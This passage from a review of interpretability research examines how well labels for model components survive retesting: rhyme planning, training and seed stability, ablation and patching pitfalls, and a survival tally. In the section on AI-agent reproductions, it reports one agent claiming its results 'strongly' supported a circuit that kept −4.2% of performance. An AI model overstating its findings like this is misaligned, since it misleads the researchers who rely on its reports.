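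Even this doesn't rule out a plan, because the replacement didn't change the last word of the third line, and later layers could still get the original rhyme by attending to that word. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found evidence for this route in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. Adding it at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme well when they blocked attention to either position alone, but not when they blocked both.

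Changing the rhyme at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than changing it at the line break. It may only alter the sound the model has to match, which would affect an improvising model too. The words in the middle of the line provide a better test.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word ("forward planning") and shapes the words that lead up to it ("backward planning"). They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

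Their simplest task required a model to prepare only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Latents for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and removing such latents made "an" less likely. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article, strengthening the latents fivefold made "an" much more likely, but strengthening random latents didn't help.

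Couplets gave a less clear result. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, changing the rhyme latents at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. To test whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took lines written with and without the intervention, removed the last word from each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in both cases, so the altered lines did not prepare for it any better. The larger models did sometimes have latents for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", which helped set up short phrases like "in the night".

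Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the models to complete what was left. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme favoured that rhyme to a similar degree. The two teams used different tests and mostly different models, so it's still unclear how much small models prepare for a rhyme. Both found that the evidence for planning was generally stronger in larger models.

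Jacopin describes the failure to find planning at the line break as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". This seems right, partly because planning at the line break may appear only in larger models, and Jacopin estimates that Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the stress test. Jacopin also looked for latents that directly promote a rhyming word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a completed line, which is more likely to reveal latents for a plan. The choice of latent greatly affects the size of the effect. In one Qwen model, adding a different latent raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability.

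Nobody has retested the original claim on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model it was about, so it has no outcome yet. Later work limits the broader idea that language models in general plan their rhymes at the line break. Some models seem to use that position, but others get the rhyme directly from the previous line.

### Training, model size and random seeds

Even within one model, a label that fits a component at one point in training may not fit it later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four tasks, including the indirect-object task, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each snapshot, they searched for the important heads and scored how well each one fitted a known role, such as name mover.

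The roles appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion. But the heads that filled these roles changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, head 5.9 stopped acting as a "successor head", which continues sequences such as "Thursday" with "Friday", as head 11.0 took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall.

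The overall algorithm for the indirect-object task was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the model's performance depended on each step. The name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the final answer throughout training, and the figures for the other steps were generally above 50%. The same steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads.

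The claim that a model has name movers therefore needs different evidence from the claim that head 4.6 is a name mover. Finding any heads that do the job supports the claim about the model. The claim about head 4.6 was true for part of training and false afterwards, so anyone who relies on it would have to check it again whenever the model's weights change. Tigges and colleagues searched for the relevant heads again at each snapshot, so their stability result supports only the claim about the model.

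Results from the Pythia models also support relabelling negative name movers as copy-suppression heads. In Pythia, unlike in GPT-2 small, the heads with this role helped the model, because both names were already likely and the heads suppressed the one that had appeared more often. "Copy suppression" describes the heads in both cases, whereas "negative name mover" would have been misleading in Pythia.

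These results cover one model family, on tasks that small models can do. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, across 40 training snapshots and the final version. They sorted the heads by where in a sentence each one contributed. "General" heads contributed across whole sentences, while "answer-specific" heads contributed only to the answers to particular facts.

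General heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, compared with 48% for answer-specific heads. Hakimi and colleagues also compared each snapshot with the final model, dividing the number of heads that had a role in both by the number that had it in either. For answer-specific heads, this overlap was 0.2 even at the last snapshot before the final model. If the snapshot and the final model each had 99 such heads, they would share 33.

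That last comparison spans a lot of training, from a snapshot at 838 billion tokens to the final model at 2,731 billion. The categories are also broader than most functional labels, because they record where a head contributed rather than what it computed. A small change in contribution can also move a head across the cutoff into another category. Still, the pattern suggests that labels linking a head to particular facts are especially likely to go out of date. MLP layers changed roles less often, but each contains thousands of neurons, so changes within a layer could easily go unnoticed.

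Changing the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, shows even more clearly that a role isn't tied to a particular head. The heads within a layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so there's no reason for the third head in one model to match the third head in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token, then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

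Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, regardless of seed. A curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores across all models. Larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably more between seeds. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the study shows that heads with the right pattern recur, but not that they all perform the same function.

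A previous-token head is simple and useful for almost any text, which may be why it recurs so reliably. More specialised mechanisms may recur less reliably. Quirke's three tiny transformers had the same design and all learned to add and subtract perfectly, but only one developed a strong, compact representation of which operation to perform.

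## Which faults of method produce labels that later fail?

A label that fails on a new prompt or model may still describe the original case correctly. Other labels were wrong from the start because the experiment behind them did not measure what the researchers thought it did. The same few faults cause many of these errors, and most of these faults are fairly easy to check for.

### Removing the wrong part of the model

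To ablate an attention head, a researcher must first find its output in the code. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. The projection mixes all 12 heads into every number, so each head has its own slice of the list only before that step.

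Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed the slice after the projection. To see why this matters, imagine a layer with two heads that output one number each. Head 1 outputs 3, head 2 outputs 1, and the projection computes

first result = head 1 + 2 · head 2 = 5

second result = head 1 − head 2 = 2

Zeroing head 1 before the projection gives outputs of 2 and −1. Zeroing the first output after the projection gives 0 and 2, which removes part of head 2's contribution and keeps part of head 1's.

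Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small received four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057. The faulty method's top five heads included none of the correct top five, so any label based on its ranking would have gone to the wrong heads. A short automatic test catches the error by checking that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers before the projection and changes nothing else there.

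### Scores with no room to move

A correct ablation can still mislead if the score doesn't reflect the damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but 0% of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so if ablating a head hurt both tasks, the head would seem to matter only for copying. Accuracy near 100% can also hide damage, because it records only whether the right word is the model's top choice. If an ablation lowers that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, it may still be the top choice, leaving accuracy unchanged even though its log-probability falls by about 0.59.

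Huang therefore used log-probabilities, choosing the top five heads on one half of the copying prompts and testing them on the other. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. These matched controls show that the heads do matter for copying.

The evidence that the five heads specialise in copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on addition, but about 8% of random sets of five heads had at least as large a gap. In a planned rerun with 500 prompts, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. Calling the five heads in GPT-2 small induction heads would still be a mistake, because three of them are in the first layer, where an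 induction head would have no earlier previous-token head to use.

### Zero, average or swapped activations

The value that replaces a component's output determines what the ablation tests. Suppose a head outputs 10 on every prompt. Setting the output to zero removes the 10, which might ruin the model's performance. Setting it to its average changes nothing, so the head seems irrelevant. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the output varies between prompts. Zeroing can also hurt performance just by putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

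*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known, because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but swapping in activations from another input leaves it intact, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit only when researchers use zeroing. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zeroing but searched for it by swapping, and their three search methods seemed to recover it imperfectly. When the definition used swapping too, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

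The choice of replacement activations also matters in trained models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, always with the same cutoff for keeping a connection. The circuits averaged 353 connections when the search used activations from other prompts as replacements, and 2,195 when it used zeros. The replacement can even reverse the direction of an effect, as it did for one group of "cancellers" in Wang's study of function-vector heads. Repeating an ablation with a second kind of replacement would reveal a label that depends on the first.

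### Unstable faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score for a whole circuit depends on even more choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six, including which token positions to ablate and whether to remove whole components or single connections. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

The paper also retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found to keep 87% of the model's performance. Removing single connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Swapping in activations instead of averages, or ablating at every token position, tended to lower them. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did.

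Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1:

average the scores first: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

average the percentages: (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%

The original study averaged the scores first, which gives the lower figure for the real circuit too. The percentages varied widely across individual prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

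Other circuits also have scores far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one in Pythia-70M that scored 348%. A circuit can score this high if it leaves out components that work against the answer, as the indirect-object circuit did when both names were repeated.

A test can also overstate how well a circuit performs by keeping more of the model than the circuit includes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that kept only a circuit's chosen connections with tests that kept every outgoing connection from the same components. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this by testing exactly the connections they claim make up the circuit, and can expose the other problems by reporting the spread across prompts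 as well as the average.

### Changing the answer through an unused pathway

Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation, but researchers can also patch a single direction within it to find where a feature is represented. They often train the direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in the way they want. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a trained direction can change the answer as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

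Consider an activation made up of two numbers. The first is 1 if "Mary" comes before "John" in the prompt and −1 if "John" comes first, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would respond if it changed. The activations for the two name orders are A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Copying only the first number from A to B has no effect, because nothing reads it. Copying only the second has no effect either, because it is the same in both. But patching along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

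patched B = B + (A · v − B · v) · v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model's answer changes. The patch has only switched on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but the changed answer makes the direction v seem to represent the order of the names.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from one position. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups and contributes very little. Yet the researchers found a direction in that MLP that cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% when they patched it between prompts with opposite name orders.

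The MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. When they patched the MLP's whole activation, the model's preference for the right name rose by 8% instead of falling. A direction in the residual stream passed similar checks. Its effect was 140.7% in full and 127.5% without the part that the name movers can't read, and patching the whole stream had an effect of 123.6%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

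This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated many ROME edits by changing an MLP's activation along one direction. The changes had almost no effect once the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling such results illusions and points out that the first check can reject a good direction. Its example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries x to the output. Copying that number from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if a researcher first removes the part of the third number's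 direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, so the direction seems to fail.

The reply also noted that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and interpreted this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a signal often comes from several components, so one component could matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The reply also objected that their experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may simply produce the one answer it was trained on.

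The two teams agree on most of the measurements for GPT-2 small. In the reply's experiments, a trained direction changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Neither interpretation gives much reason to label the MLP as carrying the order of the names. Patching the whole MLP is a useful check, because replacing its activation should weaken the preference for the right name if the MLP normally carries this information. The check could miss two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely because similar pairs would have to exist in most MLPs between communicating components.

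### More than one circuit fits

Even with sound interventions, several explanations may fit equally well. For example, a network that computes XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check for "either input, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this task and tested every possible circuit in it. It found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit.

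For networks trained on simple logic tasks of this kind, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The paper notes that having many explanations may not matter if researchers only want to predict or control a network. But a functional label is a claim about what a component does, so it matters if several incompatible labels pass the same tests.

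Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 with a search that penalised connections it had already used. The search found two circuits for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each produced the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the rest of the model is switched off.

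An isolated circuit can also be misleading. The smallest circuit they found has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head once labelled a negative name mover, normally lowers the right name's logit, but someone who saw only this circuit might label it as helping the right answer.

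The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits that look different must work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different connections, but those connections generally helped with common tokens too, so labelling them as specialised for rare tokens would generally be wrong. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of performance.

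To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests correctly distinguished them. The study didn't look for specialisation within components or at particular token positions. Still, running each circuit on the other's inputs is a simple way to test a claim of specialisation.

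Comparing a labelled group of components with a rival group can also reveal that the label isn't unique to that group. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, did this in Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes this summary. A probe of these gates identified 254 heads that respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text. Removing them made predictions just after the marker much worse, but so did removing another group that shared only 13 heads with the first.

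Disturbing the gate signal that the probe read changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The probe had found heads that affect the loss, but the gate signal accounted for little of their effect.

### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit can also depend on which prompts the researchers used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual indirect-object prompts and found that the effects varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Search methods usually average such effects and keep the connections above a cutoff, so a small change in an average can change the circuit. If the cutoff is 0.100, for example, a slightly different set of prompts could lower a connection's average from 0.101 to 0.099 and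 remove it from the circuit. Faster methods that only estimate the effects add more error.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the original prompts and repeated the circuit search on each. They also reworded the prompts and changed the search settings. The resulting circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

Details that should be irrelevant can also change which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which their search considered the heads within each layer, and of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. With another search method, changing only the names in the prompts produced a different circuit.

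Arbitrary choices can also make two models seem more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose steps in short logical proofs, then compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each. The models seemed to share many heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equal scores, because such a rule tends to pick the same heads every time. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

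Repeating a search on resampled prompts shows how often each component appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error in the average effects, but it doesn't enable researchers to choose between circuits that fit equally well. They need a test for which the competing explanations predict different results.

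## How often have labels survived?

Nobody seems to have counted how often labels fail, because of these faults or for other reasons. A search of research preprints found no registry of functional labels and no systematic review that gives a survival rate. Lan and colleagues want the field to keep reviewing claims after publication, because new results can quickly change which ones look valid. Those reviews could eventually produce such a record. *Position* (2026) audits whether ten well-known papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It does not examine whether the claims held up.

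Several other studies do have a denominator. They count circuits, attention heads or rerun experiments, so most provide only indirect evidence about labels.

### Published circuits under strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied three statistical tests to six circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

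The tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The test allows some leeway, so the circuit has to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than at least 90% of connections added at random.

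| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four discovered circuits passed 3 of 12 tests, and none passed the equivalence test. Even the passes on independence are uncertain, because a pass means only that the test found no significant relationship. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss a real one.

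Despite these failures, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. But both included unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, without making either less faithful.

None of these tests checks what a component does. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, yet several of its labels have held up well. A circuit can include unnecessary connections or leave out useful ones even if the labels on its main heads are right.

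### How many heads have only one job?

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder on the combined output of the 12 heads in each layer. Each latent's direction has one slice per head, which gives a rough measure of how much each head contributes to it:

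head's share of a latent = length of that head's slice / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

For each head, they inspected the ten latents in which it had the largest share. Only 14 heads had ten closely related latents, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. The latents for one of these, head 10.2, suggested that it copied digits and completed web addresses. They checked this without using the autoencoder and found that removing head 10.2 hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

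The 90% figure is an estimate based on human judgement. Some of the 14 heads may have other functions that didn't appear among their top ten latents. An inspector could also miss an abstract theme that links a head's top ten latents, and wrongly conclude that the head has several functions.

A head that does several things can have a correct label that describes only part of what it does. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, criticise the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it, and naming them after the task or their behaviour on it. Head 0.1 in GPT-2 small, for example, is a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit, but its top six latents in Kissane and colleagues' survey all concern the word "of". Both descriptions could be right on different text.

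Kissane and colleagues also retested two heads already labeled as induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. Head 5.1 mostly acts when at least two tokens in a row match. When they replaced the earlier of two matching tokens in a row in natural text, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

The other label concerned the position signal in the indirect-object circuit, which the original team had not decoded. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of the two layers containing the main induction heads with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against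 setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The claim that these heads supply position therefore holds on the original prompts, but it is narrower than it first appeared.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) found even less specialisation in a larger model, Mistral-7B. Oskin recorded where all 1,024 heads attended while the model read passages from four novels, and sorted this attention into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. By this measure, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's main operation accounted for only 23% of its attention, excluding attention to "sink" tokens, which heads attend to when they have no useful output to add.

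These numbers depend heavily on the categories. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure. The survey measured only where heads attend, not what they write or how they affect the output.

Averages over ordinary text can also hide a component whose specialized function is rarely needed. In Gemma-2-2B, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identified a head with an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads. But it ranked 203rd on a measure of activity on generic text, because it acts mainly when text repeats. A diffuse average in Oskin's survey therefore doesn't refute a label that applies only in particular conditions.

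### Reproductions by AI agents

In 2026, several teams used AI agents to rerun or repeat interpretability research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to check the code, data and conclusions of 30 research projects. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. About 80% had at least one coherence failure, most often a missing test of statistical significance.

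The 90% figure is weak evidence about published labels because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and problems such as a missing software package counted as failures. The checks also found some more serious problems. In one project, a reported correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on the full dataset, because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing this. In another, an agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the indirect-object circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

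In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a survival study. They gave AI systems the main claim from each of 16 interpretability papers and had the systems design and run their own tests without access to the paper. But reviewers graded how sound the experiments were, not whether the claims held up. Human reviewers gave the best system between 83% and 92% on four criteria. An experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system plausibly explained the difference.

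In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 examine and describe 143 components from six published circuits, and used another model to judge whether its descriptions matched the experts' labels. The agent did fairly well. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory, so agreement with the published labels for that circuit doesn't independently confirm them.

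Memory probably didn't explain all of the agent's success. The researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results, and its accuracy on this circuit fell substantially once the results were more than 70% noise. With less noise, it did nearly as well as before, because it either remembered the answers or could still see the pattern.

Some disagreements also revealed problems with the experts' labels. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent didn't consistently see that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

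One way to avoid the memory problem is to use models whose components have known functions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested agents on 163 components in 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, and left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it. The agents chose the right one of five broad categories for 67% to 79% of components, depending on the underlying model. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions did worse, averaging 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. These figures measure the accuracy of new labels written by agents, not how often published labels survived retesting.

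### A tally of retested labels

The table gives a rough count based on the cases in this reference. It includes a label or claim about function if some evidence supported it and a further test gave a reasonably clear outcome, even if both came from the same study. It excludes claims about where to edit a model, as well as three unresolved cases: rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect of hallucination neurons on compliance, and the heads in the parenthesis network.

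In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) identified four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to test whether a token had appeared before. Head 3.0 seemed to give more false alarms as the number of different tokens grew, closely following a theoretical curve, but the texts with more different tokens were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head responded to every new token, whether the text contained 5 different tokens or 180. Balogh kept the label for the other three heads and reclassified head 3.0 as attending to earlier text in general.

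The control undermines the claim that head 3.0 tests for membership, but perhaps not the older label of duplicate-token head. Kissane and colleagues identified it as one from eight of its top ten latents, and in Balogh's first test it attended to repeated words 51 times as strongly as the baseline.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that help a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. In a 410-million-parameter model, the heads' behaviour was fairly robust to changes in word position and part of speech. It was much less robust in a 14-million-parameter model, where the heads may do something simpler that happens to help.

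| Label or claim | Result of later tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads match and copy repeated text | Found in many model families | Survived |
| Function-vector heads carry task information | Ablations gave similar results in more models | Survived |
| Name mover | Similar heads also copy colours | Survived |
| Backup name mover | One of several forms of self-repair | Survived |
| S-inhibition head | Works on new prompts | Survived |
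| Previous-token head in the indirect-object circuit | Still used when names repeat | Survived |
| Middle-layer MLPs help recall facts | Holds on average | Survived |
| Curve detector | Passed seven kinds of test | Survived |
| Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 detect earlier tokens | Passed the fixed-length control | Survived |
| Simple account of how induction heads match | Heads use more context in natural text | Narrowed |
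| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Not the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models | Narrowed |
| Head 5.1 is an induction head | Mostly needs a longer match | Narrowed |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads supply position | Depends on the word "and" | Narrowed |
| Three-step indirect-object algorithm | Doesn't cover two repeated names | Narrowed |
| Knowledge neuron | Affects recall, but storage unproven | Narrowed |
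| Hallucination neuron, as a predictor | Works mainly on factual questions | Narrowed |
| BERT neuron 221 detects questions about songs | Different pattern in each dataset | Narrowed |
| GPT-4's best neuron descriptions | Only partly predict activity | Narrowed |
| "Starts with S" latent | Misses some words | Narrowed |
| Trigonometric algorithm for modular addition | Fits only some networks | Narrowed |
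| Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M is a name mover | True for part of training | Narrowed |
| Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is a previous-token head | Main target in 42% of texts | Narrowed |
| Disambiguation heads | More robust in the larger model | Narrowed |
| Negative name mover | Copy suppression | Relabelled |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress only false answers | They suppress true ones too | Relabelled |
| Attention adds angles in the "clock" network | Points are added first | Relabelled |
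| Matrix account of group composition | Unified account fits about half the networks | Relabelled |
| Coset account of group composition | Unified account fits about half the networks | Relabelled |
| Head 3.0 tests for earlier tokens | Attends to earlier text in general | Relabelled |
| Head 0.0 in Qwen selects addition | Carries general information about the question | Relabelled |

Of the 30 cases, 9 survived, 14 were narrowed and 7 were relabelled. The survival rate is 77% (23 of 30) if narrowed labels count as surviving, and 30% (9 of 30) if they don't. Which rule makes sense depends on how people use the label. A narrowed label is enough for understanding what the name movers do on one kind of sentence, but not for monitoring every conversation for a hallucination signal.

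No label in the table was overturned, partly because researchers who find a label wrong usually suggest a replacement, so the outcome counts as a relabelling.

Several outcomes were hard to classify. For example, Kissane and colleagues found signs that on prompts where the right name follows "and", an S-inhibition head works partly by drawing attention to that name, not only by steering attention away from the other one. Counting this label as narrowed would lower the stricter survival rate to 27%. The survival rates also depend on what counts as one case, since five of the rows concern induction heads.

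### Why the tally is not a survival rate for all labels

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when the labels are chosen at random. If 8 of 20 such labels survived, the estimated rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%. The same calculation for the 30 cases gives 17% to 48% under the stricter rule and 59% to 88% under the looser one. These two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of rule matters more here than sampling error.

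The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and randomly chosen, and they are neither. Eleven of the 30 cases concern GPT-2 small, and many come from the same circuit. Haklay and colleagues note that researchers have studied only a few circuits well, and two of their own six tasks were versions of the indirect-object task.

Researchers also have more reason to retest labels that are famous or look doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 published labels are right. If researchers retest 5% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, they will retest 40 of each. Half of the retested labels will survive, although 80% of all the labels are right.

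A label's fame could bias the estimate in either direction. Researchers may build on a label because it has already passed informal checks, which would make famous labels better than average. But researchers also test famous labels more, which gives them more chances to find exceptions. If each test had a 20% chance of narrowing a correct label, about 33% of such labels would survive five tests unchanged, compared with 80% after one. Some of the labels that survived in the table may simply have been tested fewer times.

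Publication bias is harder to judge. In many fields, studies that find nothing new are less likely to be published. A study that merely confirms a label might therefore go unpublished, which would make labels look less reliable than they are. Failed attempts to reproduce a label might also go unpublished, especially if the researchers suspect a bug in their own code, and that would have the opposite effect. The search for a survival rate found no measurement of either effect in interpretability.

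Most labels are never retested. Huang, Geiger and colleagues retested only about 0.1% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, all high-scoring, so their results can't be applied directly to the rest.

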